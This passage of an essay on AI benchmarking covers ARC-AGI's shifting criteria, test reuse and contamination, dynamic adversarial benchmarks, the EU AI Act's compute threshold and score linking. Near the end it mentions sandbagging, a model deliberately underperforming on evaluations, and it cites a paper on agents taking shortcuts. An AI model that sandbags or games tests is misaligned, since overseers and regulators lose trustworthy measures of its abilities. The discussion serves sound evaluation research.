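Reasoning models are useful outside ARC-AGI, above all in programming and mathematics. ARC Prize (2025) credits its test with having "pinpointed the arrival" of such systems. As a claim about measurement, this is fair, since scores barely moved as ordinary models grew and then jumped when reasoning models appeared. But the jump is not evidence that the test led to their development, and OpenAI had plenty of other reasons to want a model that could reason.

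Test-time training is a better candidate, because the 2024 contest made it prominent, though the technique is older. Akyürek and colleagues (2024) developed a version for ARC and also tried it on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, where it raised accuracy from 50.5 to 57.8 per cent. It thus helped on tasks that look nothing like coloured grids, though much less than on ARC.

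Program search has also found a little use beyond ARC. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a system without any neural network that solves 13.33 per cent of ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. A variant rediscovers known differential equations from sparse, noisy measurements. Rediscovering a known equation is easier to arrange than finding a new one, so this is a promising demonstration but not yet a tool that scientists depend on.

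There is less evidence about the harnesses. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. Astra did something similar without being told to, translating game mechanics into logical rules and its own shorthand. Writing down a theory and testing it ought to help with many problems. But the 99 per cent score is on the public games, which the foundation refuses to count because designers can study them.

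The test most clearly affects what researchers work on. ARC Prize (2024) reports that at least seven well-funded start-ups had changed their priorities to work on it, and that the organisers had heard of new efforts inside several large companies. The contest received 47 papers in 2024, 90 in 2025 and 708 in 2026. These are the organisers' own counts, but when a start-up changes its plans because of a test, that change is a constitutive effect. It is impossible to say whether the same people would otherwise have done something more useful.

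### One small organisation

Chollet, Knoop and Kamradt lead the foundation, and its own game studio built the third version of the test. The foundation's prize money has grown from $20,000 to about $2 million, which gives its idea of intelligence a reach that few academic theories have. Its written policy is to release new versions roughly every year, partly because a little information about the hidden puzzles may leak each time a company's model is tested on them.

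In November 2025 ARC Prize announced that five AI laboratories whose models it tests were sponsoring the development of the third version. Under its policy, sponsors get no access to hidden tasks and no influence over design or publication, and staff with an interest in a company must stay out of decisions about that company. Chollet and Knoop also founded their own AI company, Ndea, in 2025.

An independent panel of three academics, including the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, reviews the scoring, security and publication rules. ARC Prize's description of the panel's job does not include deciding what intelligence is or which gap the next version should target. The move from puzzles to games went beyond renewal because it changed the criterion as well as the questions. But it was not much of a renegotiation, since the same people wrote both criteria.

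This arrangement is fast and has kept the series coherent, but it leaves few people to catch mistakes. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says the public games are easier than the hidden ones, while the testing policy says they are harder. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores of 13.3 on the public games and 7.8 on the hidden ones fit the paper's claim. The foundation checks for overfitting by comparing scores on the two sets, and it can't interpret the gap properly without knowing which set is harder. The policy also caps each run at $10,000, yet Astra's best standard run cost $26,098.

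### Have the goalposts moved?

On an uncharitable reading, which sceptics can offer, ARC-AGI defines "intelligence" as whatever models can't do yet, so no machine will ever have it. They would say that the foundation made harder puzzles when models solved the first ones, then switched to games when models solved those, and that the next version will be about something else now that models are beating the games.

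The foundation partly agrees. In its paper, the foundation says the series measures the "residual gap" between AI and people, which is a moving target by definition. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), Knoop described plans for annual versions up to a fifth, each aimed at the largest gap that remains. The makers say the 2019 definition has stayed fixed throughout. Chollet has also said the series should end when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI, at which point AGI will have arrived.

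This answers the charge that the makers will never be satisfied, because it names a result that would satisfy them. It is less convincing as proof that the concept has stayed the same, because "efficiency in learning new skills" is broad enough to cover coloured grids, video games and almost any other new test. The experience term in Chollet's formula has also never been part of a score. The third version counts a model's moves in the game, but not the computation behind each move or the training that came before. A model that had practised on a million similar games would therefore score the same as one that had never seen a game, if both made the same moves.

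If a test-maker looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for models, a low score at launch also partly reflects that choice of tasks. Such a score shows how models do on those tasks but is a poor guide to how capable they are in general. By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, but was scoring 7.8 per cent on games that members of the public could finish in a few minutes. A headline that gave only one of these results would have misled people.

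Companies can shift the concept in the other direction. Constantin writes that OpenAI declared the era of AGI based on Astra's score of 99.9 per cent, while the test's makers said they were making no such claim. Having "AGI" in the name of a benchmark makes that mistake easy. Anyone who adopts the company's reading takes general intelligence to mean a high score on 55 hidden games, which is far narrower than Chollet's definition.

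The fourth version, due in the first quarter of 2027, should show how firmly the makers hold to their own standard. Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas. Every earlier version came with evidence that at least some untrained members of the public could do it, but most people do not come up with new ideas on demand. If the foundation can again show that ordinary people solve every task, it will be measuring the same kind of gap as before, but if only a gifted few can, it will have given up the comparison with ordinary people on which its answer to the sceptics depends.

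## Does renewing the questions help? Theory and experiments

The ARC Prize Foundation plans a new version of its test roughly every year, partly because it expects a test to wear out with use. Image recognition researchers had the same worry because they had tuned their models against the same few test sets for almost ten years. In 2019, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, found that those tests had held up better than many people feared.

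### Ten years of ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two benchmarks in which a model has to name the object in a picture, and copied the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. They tested models from the whole decade on 10,000 new images.

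| Model | Original ImageNet test (%) | New test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors, a method older than modern neural networks | 35.1 | 24.1 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 |
| PNASNet, the best on the original test | 82.9 | 72.2 |

Every model lost roughly 11 to 14 points, equivalent to about five years of progress. The newest models lost slightly less than the older ones. PNASNet led AlexNet by 26.4 points on the old images and by 28.2 on the new ones, and the order of the models hardly changed. This suggests that the drop was not due to score inflation. If researchers had gained points by adapting their models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning.

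Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were simply a little harder. When they built a test from only the easiest of their candidate images, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original test.

Comparing old and new models can't rule out inflation that affected all of them equally. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, avoids that problem by comparing two sets of scores from 120 contests on Kaggle, the data science platform. Kaggle usually splits a contest's test set at random into a public and a private part. Contestants see their public scores throughout the contest and can keep resubmitting, but they see their private scores only at the end. With a random split, neither part should be harder than the other, so any systematic gap between the scores would be due to contestants adapting to the public part.

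Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of such a gap. Even among the best submissions, it was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions were mostly contests with a tiny test set or a split that was not really random. They left changes in rank out of their analysis because chance alone will reorder contestants whose scores are nearly equal. The evidence that rankings hold up therefore comes from the image benchmarks.

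A rough calculation shows why reuse did so little harm on large tests. On a test of 10,000 questions, a model that is right 80 per cent of the time has a standard error of 0.4 points. If a team picks the best of fifty equally good versions, and their errors are independent, the winner's score will be about 2.25 standard errors too high, or 0.9 points. On a test of 100 questions, it would be about 9 points too high.

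### What a language model has already read

These results have little bearing on contamination in language models. The Berkeley studies mainly measured the effect of repeated testing. Researchers trained their image models on a separate set of images, so they could learn about the test images only through the scores.

Developers try to remove test questions from a language model's training text by searching for exact matches, but *BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper on AI agents that take shortcuts, cites research showing that this can miss paraphrased questions. Test material can also enter the training text indirectly, through datasets derived from the benchmark or because examples from one source ended up in both the training text and the test.

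New questions are a direct remedy for this. LiveCodeBench, a coding test launched in 2024, collects problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared, so an evaluator can use only those published after a model's training data ended. LiveCodeBench reported that one of DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on problems from after its release than on older ones, while OpenAI's models held fairly steady. Harder problems are unlikely to explain the drop, because the other models did not fall in the same way. LiveBench, which started the same year, extends the idea beyond coding by regularly adding questions based on recent sources such as mathematics competitions and news articles.

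Questions with known dates can expose memorised answers, as the disguised projects did for SWE-bench. But each new batch resembles the last, so a developer can still prepare for the kind of question it will contain.

### Practising for the kind of question

Some developers choose training data with the test in mind. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method called benchmark-targeted ranking. A program first converts benchmark questions and a sample of documents into lists of numbers, which are close together for similar texts. It then scores each document by its closeness to the benchmark questions. A second model learns to predict these scores, so that it can rank billions of documents with little compute. The language model trains on the highest-ranked documents. Most of these could be ordinary web pages, so a search for leaked questions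 would find nothing wrong.

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" to mean any practice that brings knowledge of the test into training. They show that it can spoil comparisons, though they don't regard it as cheating. They tested 56 language models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, those from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones.

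Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training before each test. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little, which left the two groups about half a point apart on each test.

To check this explanation, they gave the practice to only some copies of the older models. Those copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than the unpractised ones, much like the lead of the newer models. When both sets of copies then had the full practice, the difference disappeared again.

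A further experiment helps to separate practice from memorisation. In HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, the evaluator usually doesn't show the model the possible answers, but checks which one the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In this format, newer and older models did about equally well. When the researchers listed the answers and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag. The questions were the same in both formats, so memorising them would probably have helped in both. When the researchers removed the list of answers from MMLU, the newer models' lead on that test almost vanished.

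The newer models had therefore become better at multiple-choice tests without necessarily knowing more. This is a system change, because the skill carries over to new multiple-choice questions. It is also score inflation for anyone who reads MMLU as a measure of knowledge. New multiple-choice questions would not have revealed the inflation, since the newer models would have scored higher on those too.

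The mathematics result is harder to interpret. A model probably learns more about the format than about law or medicine from a hundred thousand multiple-choice questions, but it may well learn mathematics from 600,000 mathematics problems. If so, the newer models' lead on GSM8K reflected a real difference in ability, which the older models made up with extra practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues show that the lead came from preparation that is easy to supply, but they don't show that this preparation was useless.

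### Equal practice as a remedy

Two of the same researchers later tried equal practice on a larger scale. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks, first as they were and then after training each model on the practice questions for each benchmark. They used Kendall's tau to measure how closely two benchmarks' rankings agreed. Tau is 1 if the rankings put every pair of models in the same order and 0 if they agree on only half of the pairs. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on about 76 per cent of pairs before the training and about 88 per cent after it.

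Before the practice, even benchmarks on the same subject often ranked models differently. Average agreement among the mathematics tests was 0.55 before the practice and 0.84 after it. Zhang and colleagues contrast the earlier disagreement with the era of ImageNet, when a ranking on one image test usually carried over to others. Their result suggests that unequal preparation explains much of the disagreement between language benchmarks.

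Unlike an ordinary test, the method estimates how good a model could become after further training. This is useful to a company that plans to adapt a model, but someone who uses a chatbot as it comes will care more about the unadjusted score. After equal practice, a single underlying factor also accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in scores, so users could learn less from the tests about each model's particular strengths.

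Equal practice also requires access to the models and a supply of suitable training questions. Zhang and colleagues used models with no more than 14 billion parameters, and outsiders can't train most leading commercial models in this way. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) removes the need for training questions by using a form of reinforcement learning at test time. This brought the rankings on GSM8K and another mathematics test, MathQA, much closer together. But the method still changes the model, so it doesn't solve the access problem.

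### Dynabench: questions written to defeat the model

LiveBench renews its questions on a schedule. Dynabench, a website that researchers at Facebook and several universities launched, looks for new questions that current models get wrong. A person writes an example and immediately sees how a current model answers (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, *Dynabench*, 2021). If the model gets it wrong, other people check that the example is valid and that a person would get it right. Researchers use the collected examples to test models and to train better ones, then put an improved model on the site and begin another round.

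The first four tasks were answering questions about a passage, recognising whether a text is positive or negative, detecting hate speech, and natural language inference, which means deciding whether one statement follows from another. For example, "The shop shuts at five on Sundays" implies that the shop opens on Sundays. Models that scored over 90 per cent on older inference tests scored no higher than 50 per cent on the questions from the second and third rounds.

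Low scores on such questions partly reflect how people chose the questions, as with ARC-AGI. The hate speech project offers better evidence that the process can improve a model. Over four rounds, trained analysts wrote posts that the current model misjudged, and the researchers retrained the model after each round. The final model scored 94 per cent on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, and did better than the models that HateCheck's makers had tested.

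Kiela and colleagues acknowledge that people trying to trick a model may write strange sentences that nobody would otherwise use. They may also concentrate on its latest weakness, so that each new model forgets something an earlier one knew. The researchers therefore recommend testing models on every past round and on good fixed tests. The questions also cost more, at about $1 each for the inference task, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for two older datasets. The price tends to rise as models improve, because people need more attempts to fool them.

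### Three rounds, and then no guarantee

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, proved that such a loop may never find and fix every weakness, even under generous assumptions. They assume a fixed population of cases, each with a right answer. Whatever mixture of cases the benchmark contains, developers can train a model that gets at most a share *ε* of it wrong. People can then find a representative sample of the model's errors across the population. The next benchmark gives equal weight to the original cases and to each batch of errors so far. After the last round, the models from all the rounds vote on each case.

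Suppose that *ε* is 0.1 and that the first benchmark is representative of the population.

1. The first model is wrong on at most 10 per cent of the population.
2. The second benchmark is half original cases and half errors of the first model. The second model may get 10 per cent of it wrong. Even if all these mistakes are in the half made up of errors, it fails on at most 20 per cent of that half. Both models are therefore wrong together on at most 20 per cent of 10 per cent, or 2 per cent of the population.
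3. The third benchmark has three equal parts, so the third model fails on at most 30 per cent of each earlier model's errors. It shares at most 3 per cent of the population with the first model's errors. The second model may be wrong on up to 20 per cent of the population, so the third shares at most 6 per cent with it.

A vote of three is wrong only if at least two of the models are wrong, which happens on at most 2 + 3 + 6 = 11 per cent of cases, or 11*ε*² in general. Mathematicians usually ignore the constant and say that the error falls from order *ε* to order *ε*², here from 0.1 to 0.01. With the constant included, the guarantee at *ε* = 0.1 is no better than for a single model. The benefit appears when errors are rarer. At *ε* = 0.01, the vote is wrong on at most 0.11 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent for one model.

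More rounds may not help, because every new batch of errors makes up a smaller share of the benchmark. Shirali and colleagues construct an unfavourable example in which all the models fail on the same small group of cases. With *ε* = 0.1, this group is 0.125 per cent of the population and makes up 5 per cent of each model's errors. A new model can fail on the whole group, make some new mistakes elsewhere and still stay within the 10 per cent error it is allowed. After twenty rounds, a developer could submit an old model again, because the errors people found in it now make up less than 5 per cent of the benchmark. The vote never corrects the shared group, however long the loop continues. In general, the error can remain at *ε*²/8 or more.

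The proof concerns the worst case, so it shows only that further rounds might achieve nothing. To see how often something similar happens, Shirali and colleagues simulated the loop with small models on CIFAR-10 and on a set of inference questions. In each of 20 or more rounds, they gave more weight to whatever the latest model got wrong, then trained another. The error levelled off above zero, although a perfect score was possible in principle. Runs in which the early models shared errors in the way the proof describes tended to end with more errors.

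A more elaborate design gives a better guarantee when *ε* is small. The organisers run three rounds and let the three models vote, as before. They then treat that vote as a single model, use its errors to start another three rounds, and do the same once more. A final vote combines the three results. This reduces the error to order *ε*³, or 0.001 in the example if one again ignores the constant. But the constant is now 543, so the guarantee is better than that for three rounds only when *ε* is below about 2 per cent.

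The design takes nine rounds, and the organisers have to run the three groups one after another because each depends on the errors of those before it. A design with another layer would take 27 rounds. Shirali and colleagues knew of no real experiment with more than 20.

### When the answer key is unreliable

So far every case has had a right answer. In practice people make mistakes or disagree, and then the loop can make a benchmark worse.

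Suppose that 20 per cent of the cases have labels that are in effect random. Nobody can predict a random label, so the first model will get about half of these cases wrong, or 10 per cent of the population. With *ε* still at 0.1, it may also be wrong on up to another 10 per cent for ordinary reasons. At least half of its errors are then cases that no model could learn. Half of the next benchmark comes from the original cases and half from these errors, so the share of unlearnable cases rises from 20 per cent to at least 35 per cent. A model trained on it has fewer learnable cases to learn from.

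OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified suggests that a new benchmark built from a model's failures is likely to also include many faulty questions.

### Twenty rounds with real people

Wallace, Williams and colleagues ran the longest test of the method in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021). To make 20 rounds affordable, they limited the inference task to ten passages. Paid workers read a passage and wrote statements that did or did not follow from it. One group wrote without seeing any model, a second tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements a round, and other workers checked them.

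Two statements about a passage on the physicist Michael Faraday show the difference. In the last round, someone who saw no model wrote that Faraday's mother was named Margaret. Someone who faced the retrained model wrote that Faraday "had at least nine uncles and/or aunts". This follows from the passage, but the model got it wrong.

The researchers then trained the same starting model on each group's statements and tested it on about 1,000 new ones, which they and other specialists had written without trying to fool any model. For the first four rounds, the ordinary statements produced the best results. Progress then slowed for that group, and by the end the statements written against the retrained model were ahead. Training on them gave 84.4 per cent accuracy, with 26 per cent fewer errors than training on the ordinary statements, which implies about 79 per cent accuracy for the ordinary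 ones. People scored 93.2 per cent.

Each statement aimed at a model cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. But adding more ordinary statements had almost stopped helping, so buying twice as many would probably not have closed the gap. A different, newer model also benefited, scoring 85.8 per cent after training on the statements written against the retrained model and 83.1 per cent after training on the ordinary ones.

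The gain did not extend to other tests of inference. On two of them, the models from all three groups did about as well as the model they had started from. This isn't very surprising with only ten passages, but the experiment gives no evidence of a general improvement in reasoning.

This experiment is compatible with the theorem, even though the benefit appeared only after the point at which the theorem no longer guarantees any. The theorem limits what organisers can count on in the worst case, and real workers and models may do better. It also treats each benchmark as if it contained unlimited examples. In the experiment, every round added a few hundred statements to a small collection, and a model can learn from these even if the loop has no other advantage. Wallace and colleagues also kept retraining one model, whereas the theorem concerns a vote among many.

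The end of the experiment looks like what the theory would predict. Wallace and colleagues stopped after 20 rounds because the scores had begun to level off, well below human scores. But the limits of the model they used could also have caused the plateau.

### Whose cases, and whose answers?

Shirali and colleagues count a loop as successful if it reduces errors in the fixed population they start from, so their theorem can't be used to judge whether that population contains the right cases. Dynabench began with tasks in English. A hate speech model could improve there for many rounds and still be useless to people who receive abuse in Danish, because none of the errors that matter to them would enter the benchmark.

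The answers raise a harder problem, because in the theorem, disagreement about a label counts as noise. People who disagree about whether a joke about a religion is hateful aren't answering at random, and may have different ideas of what should count as hate. A loop designed to find a model's errors will keep bringing up such posts, since some people will call either label wrong.

Wallace and colleagues kept a statement only if all three people who checked it agreed, or four out of five after a second look. That is sensible for a passage about Faraday, where a disputed statement is probably just badly written. For hate speech, the same rule would discard the posts that show where people dispute the definition. If the organisers kept those posts in a separate file, the people affected by the definition would have concrete cases to argue about when renegotiating it.

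## Who should change the criteria, how often and at what cost

AI companies mostly change the criteria of success by quoting different tests, and seldom hold an organised debate about what a benchmark should reward. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark that 11 leading developers featured when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2 per cent appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5 per cent appeared with only one model. Even the most popular, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

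Developers also change what a test is said to measure without changing the test. LiveCodeBench was built to measure coding, but only 53.7 per cent of announcements presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Known faults don't necessarily stop developers from using a benchmark. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29 per cent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. More than 60 per cent of that year's mentions of the test came after the report. The criticism didn't stop the test's use from growing, though it would probably have grown anyway because the test was new.

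These figures cover a single year and don't include developers' reasons for dropping a test. Some benchmarks that appeared only once may be new or highly specialised. Still, developers were revising the criteria at almost every release without negotiating with anyone. In 36 cases, a developer reported its own model's results on a benchmark it had helped to create.

### Three ways of deciding what quality is

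In *Quality*, Dahler-Larsen describes three models of how people come to define quality. In the deliberative model, the people concerned debate what they want, as citizens do in a democracy. In the metrological model, specialists try to measure a quality as precisely as possible. In the configurative model, a definition emerges from the way many people, instruments and organisations happen to fit together. He worries most about the configurative model because it can push aside both debate and careful measurement, and then persist without anyone having to justify it.

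AI benchmarking is mostly configurative. A researcher publishes a test, a company finds that its new model does well on it, journalists repeat the score, and rival companies feel obliged to report theirs. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reaches a similar diagnosis using the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's idea of structural injustice, harm that arises when many people follow ordinary, defensible practices. It considers the harm avoidable because the largest companies could change these practices, though they benefit from leaving them alone.

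Most proposed remedies involve either better measurement or deliberation over the criteria, and neither can replace the other. We can't decide how cautious a chatbot should be about medical questions by making a test more precise, or find the broken tasks in SWE-bench by holding a public meeting.

### Why not everything can be open at once

Dahler-Larsen compares evaluating something with turning a screw. If the screw is stuck and the person holding the screwdriver has no firm footing, they turn instead of the screw. An evaluation has to open its object to doubt while remaining fairly free from doubt itself. The contestability differential is the difference in how open to doubt the two are. People are less likely to doubt an evaluation if they trust its method, believe in its purpose and think well of the organisation in charge. Without this support, the organisation needs the power to impose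 the evaluation.

The gap can fail to open when an object is too firmly established to be questioned, which is why countries don't evaluate their flags or royal families. It can also fail to open when people distrust the indicators or suspect manipulation, and the evaluation becomes more disputed than its object. SWE-bench Verified came close to this after OpenAI's audit, when a failed task could be evidence of a flaw in the test as easily as in the model.

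If the criteria were always open to renegotiation, a developer could answer every bad score by reopening them, and no score would mean much. But Dahler-Larsen also distrusts evaluations that are too secure against challenge, especially those backed by powerful organisations. In his words, "Everything can be contested, but not much at the same time." He wants a democracy to give each evaluation only as much protection as it needs, and only for a time.

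One practical option is for the people involved to set the criteria for a stated period, accept the results, and then reconsider the criteria. Experts could still correct plain errors in the meantime.

The length of that period is a problem because AI advances faster than people can negotiate new criteria. The Danish negotiation over how to measure research took almost four years, and one that long would have ended well after SWE-bench Pro had stopped being useful. ARC-AGI's makers can redesign their test roughly every year largely because so few people have to agree.

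Criteria can stay useful for longer than questions, though. The criterion "a maintainer would merge this code" could outlast many sets of coding tasks. It might be reasonable to replace the questions every few months and reconsider the criteria every few years, or sooner if there is evidence that the criteria are doing harm. These intervals are a guess, and tests of medical advice may need different ones from tests of coding.

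A fixed review date would also help critics, because they wouldn't need a high rank to start a review. Dahler-Larsen describes a conference at which a lecturer attacked a new system that scored researchers by their publications. The speaker replied that scores correlated strongly with researchers' reputations, which implied that only weak researchers had reason to complain. Critics must score well to avoid that suspicion, but people who score well have less reason to object. AI developers face much the same difficulty. Cohere's researchers had to criticise Chatbot Arena while competing on it, whereas Yale was ranked first when it challenged the law school ranking.

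### The European Union's threshold

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in providing for changes to its own criteria. It places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means the models are capable enough to cause large-scale harm. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators judge with technical tools that include benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can make that decision on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. The law presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic computer calculations).

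A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in training. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24

which is just below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens the same model would use 1.02 × 10^25 operations and cross it, although users would probably notice little difference.

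Computation appeals to regulators, as waiting times appeal to hospital managers, because it is easy to count. But it measures what goes into a model instead of what the model can do. If better methods produced the same abilities with a third of the computation, a model could have the abilities that worried lawmakers and still fall well below the threshold. The Commission would then have to designate it individually.

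Article 51 lets the Commission amend the threshold and add benchmarks and other indicators as technology develops. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would change which models qualify but keep computation as the sign of risk. Adding a benchmark would come closer to a renegotiation, because it would change what kind of model counts as risky. Under the Act's general procedure for such amendments, the Commission must first consult experts named by the member states. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can then block the change. Members of the public can usually comment on drafts, but the procedure doesn't reserve a place for the people the models affect.

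The Commission has been slow to use this power. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. One advantage of delay is that companies know which rules apply to them.

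In July the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). One change, in the text collected in *AI Act Documents*, allows some requirements for "high-risk" systems, a separate category, to be reduced where other EU product laws already give at least equal protection. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus changes more cosmetic than real and thinks Brussels mainly gained time. The reform apparently left the threshold unchanged, since the copy of Article 51 in *AI Act Documents* still gave it as 10^25 in September.

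The threshold mattered more after 2 August. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission gained powers that day to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

If the threshold had shaped models, we would expect unusually many just below 10^25 operations, and ideally company records showing that developers stopped there to avoid the extra duties. There is no good public evidence of either. The forecast that tens of models would cross the threshold suggests that it isn't deterring the leading developers, which makes sense because models that cross it face extra duties rather than a ban. Smaller companies near the threshold may behave differently.

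The threshold may have slightly changed how people talk about risk. Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) described such models partly by their very advanced computing. One sentence in a news story is weak evidence of redefinition, though a shallow redefinition would first appear in news coverage like this.

Replacing computation with benchmarks would bring other difficulties. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, draws on about 110 studies and concludes that benchmarks need as much scrutiny as the models they test. It also discusses sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. A company normally wants a high score, but it would have a reason to want a low one if high scores brought legal duties. Computation is a cruder sign of danger, but it would be harder to fake without falsifying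 records.

### What a new criterion costs

Changing a test makes it harder to compare new models with old ones. Testers can often fix this by running a few models on both versions and working out how the scores correspond. Suppose they run three models on an old test and two possible replacements.

| Model | Old test | Replacement 1 | Replacement 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 35 |
| B | 70 | 35 | 50 |
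| C | 80 | 50 | 20 |

On the first replacement, every 15 points correspond to 10 on the old test, so

old score = 60 + (new score − 20) × 10/15

A later model that scores 65 on this replacement would have scored about 60 + 45 × 10/15 = 90 on the old test, so there is no need to run it on both.

This conversion is already questionable, because 65 is higher than any score used to derive the formula. The same formula converts a new score of 95 to 110 out of 100. Statisticians avoid such results by using an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0 and 100. Such a curve through models A and C would convert 65 to about 86, and 95 to about 97.

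The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI publishes, applies the same idea to many benchmarks at once. It gives each model one ability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a steepness, *a*. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

so a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. As long as enough models have taken overlapping sets of benchmarks, the index can compare two models that have never taken the same one.

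The second replacement puts the models in a different order, so its scores can't be meaningfully converted to old ones. The best-fitting straight line now slopes downwards and converts a new score of 65 to an old score of 60. By that conversion, a model that beat all three others on the new test would have tied for last on the old one.

When a link fails in this way, the new criterion may be rewarding something the old one ignored, and if so, the renegotiation has made a real difference. In AA-Omniscience, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 beats Gemini 4 Carbon on accuracy but scores lower than it when wrong answers lose points. Converting one kind of score into the other requires knowing how often each model guesses.

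The order can also change by chance, or because some developers trained their models more for the new format, so testers need to compare many more than three models before they attribute the change to the new criterion. An unchanged order isn't conclusive either. Today's models may do well on both tests because their developers trained them for both, and a later model built only for the new test could do well on it and badly on the old one.

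The Epoch index therefore works better for renewed tests than for renegotiated ones. It is based on the assumption that one number can describe a model's ability, so a benchmark that ranks the models in a different order fits it poorly. A reader who followed only the index could miss a change in what people want from a model.

Where no link holds between the old and new scores, the honest solution is to publish both for a while. That costs money because somebody has to run older models on the new test. Ten runs as expensive as GPT-6 Astra's best standard run on ARC-AGI-3 would cost about $260,000. Some older models are also no longer available.

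### Retirement dates

The makers of a benchmark could announce from the start when they will stop publishing scores. Most AI benchmarks fall out of use without an end date. Baack and colleagues found that 71.9 per cent of those featured in 2025 had come out in the previous three years. An end date would matter for the few that last, such as MMLU, which was released in 2020 and was still the tenth most popular despite known mistakes in its answer key.

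Without a plan, a criterion can disappear because its owner loses interest. Many researchers who study abusive language in AI have relied on Perspective API, an online service that rates how toxic a text is. Branford and Kraft describe its scores as an accepted standard, although the service is about to close. The researchers who adopted that standard will have to replace it at a time they didn't choose.

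A fixed end date could force makers to retire a test that still works. ImageNet, for example, was still useful after ten years. A fixed date would also attract lobbying, since a company with the top score would want an extension and a company selling the successor would want an early end. Makers can limit this by setting the date before anyone has a score to protect. A review date would be safer than an automatic end, provided that the makers had to justify keeping the test. Either way, they can't stop developers from quoting old scores.

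### Stating the claim before building the test

Kalaitzidis proposes a four-step audit that begins with what people claim a system can do. For the claim that a model can repair faults in unfamiliar software, the steps might be as follows.

1. State the claim as developers and the public use it.
2. Identify the theory behind it. Here, repairing a fault means finding its cause in the code and not recalling a published solution.
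3. Work out what the theory requires of the system and the test. The model must be able to inspect and run the code, and the project must be new to it.
4. Check whether a system without the ability could pass, and whether the test might miss a system that has it.

SWE-bench fails the fourth step because a model can pass by remembering the official repair, and a correct repair can fail for lacking a particular function name.

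Kalaitzidis proposes that testers interrupt the feedback to systems that supposedly learn from it. If a system keeps improving as before, it wasn't learning from the feedback. He suggests using large open-ended video games for such experiments, but warns that these too could become targets if their scoring became fixed.

The audit resembles an "evaluability assessment", a check of whether something is ready for evaluation. Dahler-Larsen says evaluators once did these assessments routinely. He thinks the practice declined because belief in evaluation became so strong that nobody had to justify each evaluation.

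Kalaitzidis says people should reject his method if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in new situations at least as well as the criteria it produces. So far the method has produced candidate criteria, which still need testing on real systems.

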